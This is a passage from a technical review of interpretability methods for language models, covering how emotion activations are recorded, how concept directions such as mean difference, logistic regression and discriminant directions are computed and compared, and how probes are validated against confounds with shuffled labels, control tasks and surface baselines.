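
### Reading a text or writing one

A researcher can also record activations while the model writes a text, such as a happy story, instead of while it reads a finished one. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the two methods for 20 emotions. In the writing method, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the midpoint of each. In the reading method, the model processed three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token of each. Both methods used the middle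 layer.

Jeong judged the methods by the mean cosine between the vectors for different emotions, where a lower value means better separation. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the mean was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading. Writing gave the lower value in all seven models that allowed a comparison, by margins of 0.035 to 0.308. But the seven models belong to only four families, because three of the families include both a base model (trained only to predict text) and an instruct version. If the methods were equally good and each family counted once, writing would give the lower value in all four families by chance one time in 16.

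It is also unclear whether writing itself causes the difference. Feeding the prompt and the finished story back into the model as input would give the same activation at the midpoint, apart from rounding, because the tokens up to that point would be the same. The two methods must therefore differ in the text, the token or the processing of the vectors. The prompt is an obvious candidate, because it contains a request for a particular emotion and the model can still attend to it while writing. Recording activations on the same stories with and without the prompt would test this.

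The choice of stories can also change the result. Van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus and Gemma each write a set of stories, then ran both sets through both models. They tested whether the second axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal (how intense or activating an emotion is). With Apertus's stories, the correlation peaked at 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma. With Gemma's stories, it peaked at 0.45 and 0.41. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, so the difference cannot come from each model doing better on its own text. Jeong's writing method records each model's activations on the stories that model wrote, so comparing two models also means comparing two sets of stories.

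Another weakness of the mean cosine as a score is that noise can lower it. Suppose the activations contained nothing about emotion, only the peculiarities of individual stories. Apart from whatever all the stories share, the averages for two emotions and the neutral average would then be unrelated random vectors a₁, a₂ and n. Jeong's writing method subtracts the neutral average, giving a₁ − n and a₂ − n. If all three vectors have the same length, these differences have a cosine of about 0.5, because they share n. Vectors with no emotional content could therefore score better than the reading method's 0.665. Jeong has separate evidence from steering that the vectors relate to emotion, but the cosine alone cannot show which method captures emotion better.

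### The reported significance

Jeong tested the SmolLM2 result by leave-one-out resampling, which repeats the calculation with a different text removed each time. This gave ten values for writing, with a mean of 0.337, and three for reading, with a mean of 0.653. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of values, gave p = 0.007.

A p-value of 0.007 is the smallest two-sided value the test can give with groups of ten and three. The three reading values can occupy the 13 ranks in 286 ways, and only two of these separate the groups completely, with the reading values either all highest or all lowest. The p-value is therefore 2/286, or 0.007, for any complete separation, whether the gap between the groups is 0.3 or 0.003.

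The test also assumes independent values, but any two of the ten writing resamples share eight of their nine stories. Some of the stories may also be identical, because Jeong generated ten stories from five prompt templates without random sampling. Unless the prompts varied in some other way, there were only five distinct stories per emotion.

Jeong also reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of −107.5, which is the difference between two means divided by the spread within the groups. The leave-one-out values hardly vary, because removing one story barely changes an average over ten. With 100 stories they would vary even less, and d would be more extreme even if the difference between the methods stayed the same. The resampling does establish that no single story or passage produced the gap in SmolLM2, the only model Jeong ran it on. It doesn't show what would happen with new stories.

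### Eight settings and numerical precision

In a later paper, Jeong tries to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the other choices made with it. Jeong uses the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were run at 8-bit precision in the first paper to save memory. At that precision, the computer stores each number in 8 bits instead of the more usual 16.

For each way of recording, Jeong computed the cosine distance between every pair of emotions, then compared the resulting lists by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means two ways of recording give the same ranking of pairs, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

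| What Jeong compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, both at 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Two sets of writing settings, both at 16-bit | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing at 16-bit and at 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16-bit and writing at 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The second row changes eight settings at once:

- the number of prompt templates (five or one)
- the number of samples (ten or one)
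- whether the model picks the likeliest next token or samples at random
- the maximum length (256 tokens or 100)
- the token recorded (midpoint or last)
- the layer (the middle one or the one with the best separation)
- whether the prompt uses a chat template
- which average Jeong subtracts (the neutral one or the mean of all the emotions)

(In one place the paper defines one side of this comparison as an 8-bit recording. That would make the second and third rows identical, so the 16-bit definition given elsewhere must be the intended one.)

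Jeong concludes that these settings matter more than whether the model is reading or writing. The near-zero correlations show that "recorded while the model wrote" is too vague for others to repeat the recording. But one of the eight changes reduces the number of samples from ten to one, and a vector from a single story may be so noisy that it would not match a second recording with the same settings. Repeating each recording with new stories would show how much agreement to expect when the settings stay the same.

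The first row does not isolate the difference between reading and writing either. Jeong's reading method uses the last token, the layer with the best separation and the mean of all the emotions, while the writing method uses the midpoint, the middle layer and the neutral average. These are among the settings that the second row varies.

In the precision comparison, rounding can change which token the model writes next, and the rest of the story can then differ too. The correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 may therefore partly reflect differences between the stories. To isolate the effect of precision, a researcher would have to run the same finished texts through both versions of the model.

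Hollowell did this for two higher precisions, 16-bit and 32-bit. Averaged over the stories, the cosine between the two versions of a vector was at least 0.999994 at all three model sizes. Changing the hardware made a larger difference, of a few parts in a thousand. These results suggest that 16-bit recordings of fixed text are reliable in Gemma 2, but they do not show whether 8-bit ones are.

Float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16, also a 16-bit format, covers a far larger range with less precision. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, Jeong's float16 calculations stopped producing valid numbers from about layer 12 of 26, probably because some values were too large for the format. Jeong recommends repeating the recording in bfloat16 or a 32-bit format.

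The last row of the table compares the two papers directly. Anyone who took it as a measure of precision would underestimate the disruption in Mistral and overestimate it in Llama. Jeong therefore limited the first paper's claim about the advantage of writing to the settings that paper used.

### What a study has to report

Van der Ben and colleagues had to reconstruct their method from the description of the original Claude study because its code had not been released. They warn that small differences in procedure may explain some of the differences in their numbers. Hollowell's account of the Gemma 2 recordings is detailed enough to serve as a template.

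| Choice | What to report | Hollowell's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, base or instruct | six Gemma 2 models, each fixed to one released revision |
| Software | library, version, any changes to the weights | TransformerLens 3.3.0, weights unchanged |
| Precision | number format, not just the number of bits | bfloat16 |
| Input | the exact text, including any prompt or chat template | the story alone, with no template |
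| Layer | point in the layer and numbering | after each layer, with the first numbered 0 |
| Token | position or range, and how the study combines tokens | average from the 50th token onward |
| Subtraction | which average or other components the study removes | the average over all stories, then the main axes of variation in 500 neutral dialogues |

If the model writes the texts, the study also has to report the prompts, the length limit and the rule for choosing each next token. It should release the texts too, since a small numerical difference could lead someone else's copy of the model to write different ones.

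Hollowell released the code, the emotion vectors at every layer and the averaged activations for individual stories at selected layers, but not the 205,200 stories. Other researchers can recompute the directions from the averaged activations. They would have to generate new stories to find out whether activations at the closing period would have given a different result, because the averages don't preserve the activations of individual tokens.

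## Computing a concept direction from the activations

Once the activations are stored, the researcher has one labeled vector per text at each layer. At a given layer, let h⁺ be the activation of a happy text and h⁻ that of its sad partner, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be their averages over all n pairs. Researchers use at least seven methods to turn these vectors into a single direction. Some methods find the direction that best separates the happy activations from the sad ones, and others find the direction in which activations move when a text changes from sad to happy. These directions can be quite different, even with perfect data.

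### The difference in means

The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

d = m⁺ − m⁻ = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over the pairs

This method needs only the labels and has no settings to choose. The two expressions are equal, so how the happy and sad texts are paired doesn't affect the result. Matching the texts helps only because it keeps their other properties balanced. To score a new text, the researcher computes h·d.

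One way this method fails is through too few pairs, because averaging only shrinks the pairs' quirks from a length of r to about r/√n. Two estimates from separate sets of n pairs then have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + q/n), where q = (r/|d|)²

Henry fitted a curve of this form and got a q of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for the typical concept in Gemma 2 2B. A cosine of 0.95 requires 19q pairs, or about 63 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma. These are extrapolations, and q was 81 for Gemma in a separate pilot. With 250 pairs split into halves, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.97 in seven other models. A probe trained on one half of the Gemma pairs still classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, so the concepts were readable even though the mean difference was unstable. Henry had earlier attributed Gemma's unusual results to its architecture but has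 withdrawn that claim.

More pairs do not help if the concept takes different forms in different texts. If half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the mean difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each pair's difference. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering with the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose pair differences pointed in similar directions. The average cosine between the pair differences and d is therefore worth computing before relying on d.

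### Logistic regression and the covariance correction

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + λ|w|²

where y is 1 for a happy text and −1 for a sad one. The first part is small when every text gets a high probability for its correct label. The second part penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets how strongly.

When activations have more dimensions than there are texts, many directions separate the training texts perfectly. Without the penalty, the first part of the loss then keeps shrinking as w gets longer, so there is no best w. A small λ favours the direction with the widest gap between the nearest happy and sad texts. A very large λ gives the mean difference if there are equally many texts on both sides. Two logistic probes trained on the same activations may therefore have different directions if they use different values of λ.

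Linear discriminant analysis gets a direction from a formula instead of a search:

w = C⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻)

C is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among texts of the same class and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of C gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. One version of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses the mean difference unchanged and the other applies this correction, so a paper that uses the name should specify the version.

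The covariance matrix C is hard to estimate from a small number of pairs. When each activation has 1,024 numbers, C has 524,800 distinct entries, but 250 pairs provide only 500 activations, too few for C to have an inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to the variances on its diagonal. As that constant grows, the resulting direction approaches that of the mean difference.

### An example in two dimensions

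Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The happy texts average (1, 0) and the sad ones (0, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. This could happen if vivid writing raised both numbers and happiness raised only the first. Then

C⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

and the discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its cosine with the mean difference is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, which is an angle of 39 degrees.

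The second number has the same average in both classes, so on its own it does not separate happy from sad text. But it varies with how vivid the text is, and subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes much of the variation that vividness causes in the first. The variance of the resulting score is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, compared with 1 for the first number alone, while the class means stay 1 apart. The table gives the same results with each direction scaled to length 1. It also includes the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most.

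| Direction | Cosine with mean difference | Distance between class means | Spread within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (0.78, −0.62) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 80% |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| First principal component (0.76, 0.65) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.34 | 61% |

The accuracies assume bell-shaped distributions and a threshold halfway between the means. The discriminant brings the class means closer together but shrinks the spread by more. The principal component follows vividness, which the discriminant cancels.

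### Filters and patterns

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call these directions the filter and the pattern, following 2014 work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. The filter, (1, −0.8) in the example, is the direction that best recovers the concept from the activations. The pattern, (1, 0) in the example, is the direction in which the activations change when the concept changes. The two are the same if the variation within the classes is equally large in every direction, which is not the case in real models.

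The mean difference estimates the pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts, which is the same condition as for balanced pairs.

Trying to remove happiness from the example activations by ablating the filter leaves the class means 0.62 apart, and a new probe trained on what remains gets 59% right. Ablating the mean difference instead makes the means identical, and no linear probe can do better than 50%. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, subtracting along a single direction removes all linearly readable information about the concept only if that direction is the pattern.

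Fel and colleagues describe an existing erasure method, LEACE, that uses both the pattern and the filter. It subtracts along the pattern, by an amount computed with the filter. In the example, LEACE changes (x, y) to (0.8y, y), replacing the first number with the value predicted from the second. Ordinary ablation sets the first number to zero. Both remove happiness, but the variance of the change within a class is 0.36 with LEACE and 1 with ablation, so LEACE changes the texts' activations less.

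The same issue affects steering, because adding the filter would raise the first number and lower the second, which happiness never does. If the second number tracks vividness, the output might become duller as well as happier.

Fel and colleagues also show that the three directions in the table belong to one family. For each candidate direction, let R² be the squared correlation between the score and the label, and V the variance of the score. Maximising

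R² × V^γ

gives the discriminant when γ is 0, the mean difference when γ is 1, and the first principal component as γ grows without limit. They tested the family by training a classifier to recognise birds without relying on the background, penalising it for using the direction that represented the background. The discriminant worked worst, with 61 to 63% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Results were best for γ between 1 and 2, a range that starts at the mean difference. The classifier used DINOv2, an image model, so language models may behave differently.

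### Following the largest variation

Zou and colleagues' reading method relies on principal components. In its usual form it takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the unit vector u that maximises

average of (u·(h⁺ − h⁻))² = (u·d)² + variance of the pair differences along u

The method doesn't require labels for which text in a pair is the happy one, because the square removes the sign. For the same reason, the resulting direction may point toward sad, so the researcher has to check which way it points. The main danger is the variance term. If the pairs vary a lot in some other respect, u aligns with that variation instead of with d.

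How well this method works depends on how the texts are paired, which doesn't affect the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, unrelated happy and sad texts would give a u 36 degrees from the mean difference. If the texts in each pair shared 90% of their variance, most of the vividness would cancel in the subtraction and the angle would be 9 degrees. Standard routines for principal components can introduce another error because they subtract the average first. When applied to pair differences, this removes d and leaves only the main way in which the pairs differ from one another.

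Tigges and colleagues used two methods that need neither labels nor pairs. One takes the first principal component of the activations themselves. The other, two-cluster k-means, looks for two centres c₁ and c₂ that minimise

sum of the squared distance from each h to the nearer centre

and uses c₁ − c₂ as the direction. If the clusters happen to match the happy and sad texts, this equals the mean difference, possibly with the opposite sign. Both methods suited their film reviews, where sentiment was the obvious source of variation. In a mixed collection of texts, the largest variation is likelier to be topic, length or language. Iyer and colleagues' clusters of Reddit comments, for example, matched the emotion labels only weakly.

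### Contrast-consistent search and its ambiguity

Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search trains a probe on unlabeled pairs. Its loss adds a consistency term, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², to a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)². Neither term depends on which property the probe detects, so any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks can make both terms small. Suppose one text in each pair is set in the rain and the other in sunshine, regardless of mood. A mood probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while a weather probe that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. The search would then select the weather probe, although checking it against the labels would show that it fails to predict mood. With fewer texts than activation dimensions, a probe can usually make both terms small even if the text that scores high in each pair is chosen arbitrarily.

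Subtracting each side's average, as Burns and colleagues do, removes the effect of the answer word but not that of a property, such as the weather, that is equally common on both sides. With pairs of happy and sad texts, if the happy text is always on the same side, the subtraction makes the mean difference zero and so removes what the researcher wants to find. To avoid this, the researcher would have to assign the sides at random, in effect hiding labels that are already known. The method makes more sense for its original purpose, answering questions when the researcher doesn't have the correct answers.

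### Distributed alignment search

All the methods so far use only stored activations. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, runs the rest of the model too. For each pair, the researcher patches one activation along u with the component from its partner. The model then finishes its computation, and the search adjusts u to maximise

average of [logit of the partner's answer − logit of the original answer]

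A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. For a happy review paired with a sad one, the search looks for the direction u that most strongly shifts the model's output from "positive" to "negative". This method is more demanding than the others because it needs matched pairs, an output to score and a way to trace the effect of u back through the later layers.

Because the search optimises the output, it can find a direction that changes the answer by a route the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for happy texts and −1 for sad ones, but later layers do not use it. The second number is 0 for every text, but changing it would change the answer. Patching either number alone from a sad text into a happy one has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is the same in both texts. But patching along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) changes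 the happy text's activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which changes the answer. The search would therefore select the diagonal, even though the model never uses it to process ordinary happy or sad texts.

### How far the directions agree

Tigges and colleagues compared five methods for computing a direction, using the adjectives in their film reviews and the first layer of GPT-2 small. The cosine similarity between the methods' directions ranged from 0.726, for distributed alignment search and k-means, to 0.991, for logistic regression and the mean difference. A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them.

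They also tested the directions on ordinary web text. They took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores along each direction and asked GPT-4 whether those tokens were positive or negative.

| Method | Cosine with mean difference | Accuracy on the extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% |
| First principal component of the activations | 0.946 | 81% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.869 | 86% |
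| Two-cluster k-means | 0.831 | 78% |
| Mean difference | 1 | 80% |

Tigges and colleagues interpret the high cosines as evidence that all five methods approximate one underlying direction. However, the comparison favoured high cosines because the template held almost everything else constant and a first-layer activation still largely reflects the word itself. Even a cosine of 0.991 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and the regression direction did 9 points better than the mean difference on the web text. In a test of 27 phrases with a negated word, such as "don't doubt", the score at that word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in all 27 phrases along the regression direction and in 24 along the mean difference. These tests are small, and Tigges and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers only briefly, but the results suggest that nearly parallel directions can produce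 different scores for the same text.

Logistic regression and the mean difference also agree closely in much larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found this at every layer for honesty and compassion in models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Such agreement may be partly due to small training sets, which contain little information about how activations vary within each class. Braun, however, found that different styles of prompt gave clearly different mean-difference directions for the same behaviour, though the directions steered about equally well.

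### Which direction reads best

Henry compared the methods on new texts from the Rosetta pairs, using 17 concepts and six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each of the 102 combinations of model and concept, Henry fitted the methods to 200 pairs and tested them on another 50 at the same layer. Both texts of a pair were always in the same set, so no method could benefit from training on the near-twin of a test text.

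The average AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for the discriminant and 0.965 for the mean difference. The mean difference's lower average comes mostly from a minority of cases. Regression added only 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the mean difference already reached 0.99, but 0.119 in the 22 where the mean difference fell below 0.95. These 22 were mostly in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. For the last three, regression did as well as usual, so the activations contained the information but the mean difference missed it. The two-dimensional example gives reason to expect this when a concept's pattern lies along a direction with a lot of other variation, although Henry did not measure whether that was the cause.

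Henry also compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the pair differences. In the first version of the paper, Henry claimed without measurement that the mean difference was better. Henry withdrew the claim in the second version and ran the comparison. The mean difference scored 0.0071 AUROC higher at one choice of layer and 0.0045 higher at another, and it was ahead in all six models at both. Henry calls the methods nearly equivalent.

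The gap was larger when the two directions were less alike. Across 204 combinations of model, concept and layer, the mean difference beat the principal component by 0.003 in the 111 where their cosine was at least 0.99, by 0.139 in the 26 where it was below 0.90, and by 0.025 in the other 67. The weighted average of these figures is about 0.028, several times the reported overall gap, so the two sets of numbers cannot come from the same calculation. The trend still fits the formula, because the principal component moves away from d when the pairs vary a lot in other respects. The gap was about the same with 10 training pairs as with 200, which suggests that more data would not close it.

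### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on far more concepts, but with less careful contrasts. It tested them on 500 concepts in the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, among other settings. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The test texts included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

The comparison includes sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Each direction, or feature, then gets a description, and the 500 concepts came from these descriptions. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a direction to detect a concept and steer the model at the same time. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting the concepts.

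| Method | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.924 | 0.911 |
| Word counts, with no activations | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| First principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.742 | 0.809 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.735 | 0.755 |
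| First principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.714 | 0.712 |

On AxBench, the mean difference does as well as the probe, unlike in Henry's comparison. This may be because the probe trains on individual tokens but gives each one the label of its whole text, so in a text about a bridge, many tokens unrelated to bridges count as examples of "bridge". The principal component of pair differences does much worse than in Henry's tests. Wu and colleagues paired the texts at random, so in about half of the pairs both texts had the concept or both lacked it, and the texts in a pair shared no topic for the subtraction to cancel.

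A classifier that only counted words, without using the model, came within 0.05 of the best method at both layers, which is a reason for caution about all the high scores. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones without it in response to other instructions, so a direction learned from them can reflect the author and the topic as well as the concept. AxBench is better evidence about how the methods rank on such data than about how well Gemma encodes 500 concepts.

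### Choosing a direction for reading or for intervening

For detecting a concept, logistic regression or the discriminant usually works better when there are enough labelled texts, because both can cancel variation unrelated to the concept. This flexibility also lets them fit confounds and accidents of the training set, so their scores need stricter controls than a test on similar held-out pairs. The mean difference is a useful comparison. If regression does much better, the concept can be read from the activations but the mean difference misses it. If there are few pairs, or the mean difference changes between halves of the data, the researcher should collect more pairs before interpreting its direction.

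The mean difference from balanced pairs is the better starting point for intervening, because it estimates how the activations change with the concept. Results from AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, offer some support for this. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the mean difference scored 0.297 and the logistic probe 0.095, although the two were almost equally good at detecting concepts. Asking the model in the prompt scored 0.698. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the benchmark's poor steering results for sparse autoencoders, which they improved by using labelled data to select and describe the features. Their objection does not affect the comparison between the mean difference and the probe.

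Distributed alignment search is also designed for interventions, but a direction it finds needs testing on texts and outputs not used in the search. The label-free methods are mainly useful when labels are unavailable.

A regression probe can still help determine when to apply an intervention. Herbster and colleagues used the probe's threshold to select which tokens to steer, which preserved the large models' general abilities better than steering every token did. They also steered along the regression direction, which was reasonable because it nearly coincided with the mean difference. Once the activations are stored, computing both directions and reporting the cosine between them takes seconds. A low cosine suggests that the regression direction may be a poor choice for steering, even if it detects the concept well.

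## Testing what the probe has learned

With 250 happy–sad pairs and 2,048 numbers per activation, a linear probe can generally fit even random labels perfectly. To fit a text exactly, it has to satisfy one equation,

w·h + b = y

where y is 1 for happy and −1 for sad. The pairs give 500 such equations, and the probe has 2,049 adjustable values, namely the weights and b. If the activations are in general position (none is an exact combination of the others), the equations have a solution for every possible labelling, with 1,549 values left over. Adding texts helps slowly. Even with 4,098 texts, twice as many as the probe has adjustable values, it can still separate the two sides perfectly for half of all possible labellings.

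Regularisation, the penalty λ|w|² on long weight vectors, selects among these solutions. If happy and sad texts differ only slightly along some direction, the probe needs a large weight to use that difference, which the penalty discourages. The probe therefore relies on larger and more consistent differences, which are more likely to recur in new texts. But regularisation does not protect against confounds, because the penalty is no greater for using a consistent difference in punctuation than for using a consistent difference in mood.

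### Keeping related texts together

A held-out test can miss overfitting if the probe has trained on near-copies of the test texts. Suppose a dataset contains ten versions of "I got the job and called my mother", each naming a different relative. A random split puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set, so a probe that has only memorised the sentence labels the test versions correctly.

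Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets can lower a probe's test accuracy. If the happy text is in the training set and its sad partner is in the test set, a probe that memorised the topic will label the partner happy. A probe that always copied the label of the most similar training text could score 0%.

Topics cause a similar problem even when both texts in a pair stay on the same side of the split. If eight of every ten texts about weddings are happy, a probe can learn to label every wedding text happy and get 80% of the wedding texts in the test set right. Putting all the wedding texts on one side of the split removes this advantage.

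*The anatomy lab*, relm's software guide, probes models for sentiment and gives every text a group label. Matched texts, paraphrases and related documents share a group, and the software never splits a group. It also resamples whole groups when it estimates uncertainty, because 100 texts in 50 pairs contain less independent evidence than 100 unrelated texts.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

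In a shuffled-label test, the researcher reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including training. With matched pairs, this means swapping the two labels in randomly chosen pairs. If k of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (1 + k)/1,000. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) recommends refitting the probe for every shuffle. (A different Braun wrote the steering study in the previous section.) In his simulations, a test that resampled the texts but kept the fitted probe gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% when the probe was refitted for each shuffle.

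Probes trained on shuffled labels should score near 0.5 on average. A clearly higher average means that information about the test labels is leaking into the training. But shuffling breaks every link between texts and labels, so a higher score with the real labels shows only that the two sides differ in some way, which could be as superficial as one side having more exclamation marks.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe gains by memorising words. They give each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict it. Random labels follow no pattern, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's.

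Suppose a researcher records activations from the first layer of GPT-2 small at the adjective in each of Tigges and colleagues' film reviews, which use 85 different adjectives. These activations have 768 dimensions and mostly reflect the word itself, so a probe can fit any labelling of the 85 adjectives. If the same adjectives appear in training and test reviews, the control probe will score close to 100%. A sentiment probe that also scores 100% then has a selectivity of about zero, and its score is no evidence that the model groups positive adjectives together. On adjectives absent from the training set, the control probe falls to 50%, while a probe that has learned sentiment should still do well.

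Low selectivity does not prove that the model has not learned a property. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at all 19 training stages for two grammatical properties, one of them the distance between a word and the word it depends on. Both properties depend on the whole sentence and are harder to read than the identity of a word. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something about both properties.

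### When a control task does not fit

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) decided against control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained probes on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to read how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising the training words could not help a probe on the test words. They argue that this made a control task unnecessary.

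Wang and colleagues' results support this argument. For five properties based on word frequencies, they let no word or word sequence appear in both sets. The control probes then did worse than predicting the average, so their scores were negative. Subtracting those scores raised selectivity above the real probes' scores, and in some cases above 1, the highest score a real probe can reach.

In most sets of happy and sad texts, no text appears twice, so giving each text a random label is the same as shuffling the labels and adds nothing to the test above.

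Using different words for training and testing rules out memorisation, but the probe could still rely on word length. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe could partly predict the number of e's from the length. A control task would not detect this, because its random labels are unrelated to length. Matching the words for length would detect it, as would comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only length.

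### Words, embeddings and untrained models

A word-count classifier, trained and tested on the same split as the probe, measures how well the words alone predict the label. Wang and colleagues used an even simpler baseline for subject–verb agreement, where the probe predicts from the start of a sentence whether the verb is singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer is right 66.9% of the time, and using only the last word before the verb is right 84.7% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore beat guessing by 18 points but be about as accurate as a lookup table for that one word.

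If every pair in a set contrasts "got" with "lost", word counts separate the two sides perfectly. The probe may not rely on those words, but testing it on these pairs cannot show whether it detects happiness or only the word "got".

The embedding layer gives a similar baseline if the researcher averages over the tokens. Without averaging, a probe at the closing period can only guess, because every text has the same embedding there. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, so a probe could still tell long texts from short ones.) The averaged embedding reflects which words occur but not how they combine. If activations from layer 12, averaged the same way, give a much better score, the earlier layers have made the concept easier for a probe to detect.

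Probing an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of the score depends on training. Random layers often preserve the differences between words. Wang and colleagues' control probes scored almost the same from step 1 of training to step 143,000, so word identity was about as readable in a nearly untrained model as in the finished one. A probe could therefore detect "delighted" and "miserable" in an untrained copy. If the probe scores much higher on the trained model than on the copy, training made something readable, but that could still be a confound such as formality.

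None of these baselines reliably catches a confound that can be worded in many different ways, such as success. To detect such a confound, the researcher applies the finished probe, without retraining, to texts that separate the confound from the concept, or to new topics, writers and formats. The table shows how probes trained to tell happy texts from sad ones could pass some tests and fail others.

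| What the probe detects | Tests it can pass | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of individual texts | accuracy on the training texts | held-out pairs |
| Words such as "delighted" and "miserable" | held-out pairs, shuffled labels | a word-count classifier scores just as high |
| Success, in varied wording | held-out pairs, shuffled labels, word counts, untrained copy | happy failures and sad successes |
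| One writer's habits, such as slower pacing in sad texts | all of the above | texts by other writers |

### Subtracting a surface baseline

Braun combines several baselines into one number. The aim is to find out whether particular test questions were in a model's training data, so the probe has to separate texts that may have been in that data from texts that were not. On one widely used collection, a classifier with no access to the model was right about 86% of the time, because the two groups of texts came from different periods and differed in topic and vocabulary. A high probe score on that collection would therefore not be evidence that the model had memorized any of the texts.

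Braun's surface classifier uses the averaged embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and how predictable each text is to an unrelated language model. It uses the same type of probe and the same splits as the main test. The excess at layer l is

excess(l) = accuracy(l) − surface accuracy

If a happiness probe scores 95% at layer 12 and the surface classifier 85%, the excess is 10 points.

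This subtraction can produce false positives when the surface classifier overfits. In simulations with no real signal, Braun tested the largest excess across the layers. When the surface classifier had 96 features, matching the dimension of the simulated activations, the test gave a false positive 3% of the time. The rate rose to 53% with 400 features and 98.8% with 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier overfit, so its held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the apparent excess grew. A researcher could therefore get a positive result by adding useless features to the surface classifier.

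Comparing layers with each other avoids the problem, because the surface accuracy cancels. If the probe scores 80% at the embedding layer, the difference between the two layers is

(95 − 85) − (80 − 85) = 95 − 80 = 15 points

whatever the surface classifier scored. However, some layers may make surface differences easier to read than others do. Braun therefore measures the same layer-by-layer curve for two groups of unseen texts that differ only on the surface, and subtracts that curve. For happiness, the equivalent would be two groups of neutral texts that differ in length and vocabulary about as much as the happy texts differ from the sad ones. In two small Pythia models these curves were far from flat, varying by up to 29 points between layers for the badly matched collection.

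The correction adds uncertainty, because the curve is itself an estimate. In four tests on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the curve varied more between random splits than the shuffled-label scores did. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

A surface baseline is also a stricter test for emotion than for memory, because words like "delighted" are one way people express happiness, whereas differences in vocabulary are irrelevant to whether a model has seen a text. If a probe outperforms the baseline by a small margin, that may mean only that the texts express happiness openly.

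### Emotional texts without emotion words

Another way to deal with emotion words is to remove them from the texts. Keeman (2026) did this in *Whether, Not Which* with 96 short clinical vignettes covering eight emotions, each in three topic areas. One vignette shows grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Each vignette has a neutral counterpart on the same topic. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced texts that name or describe emotions openly.

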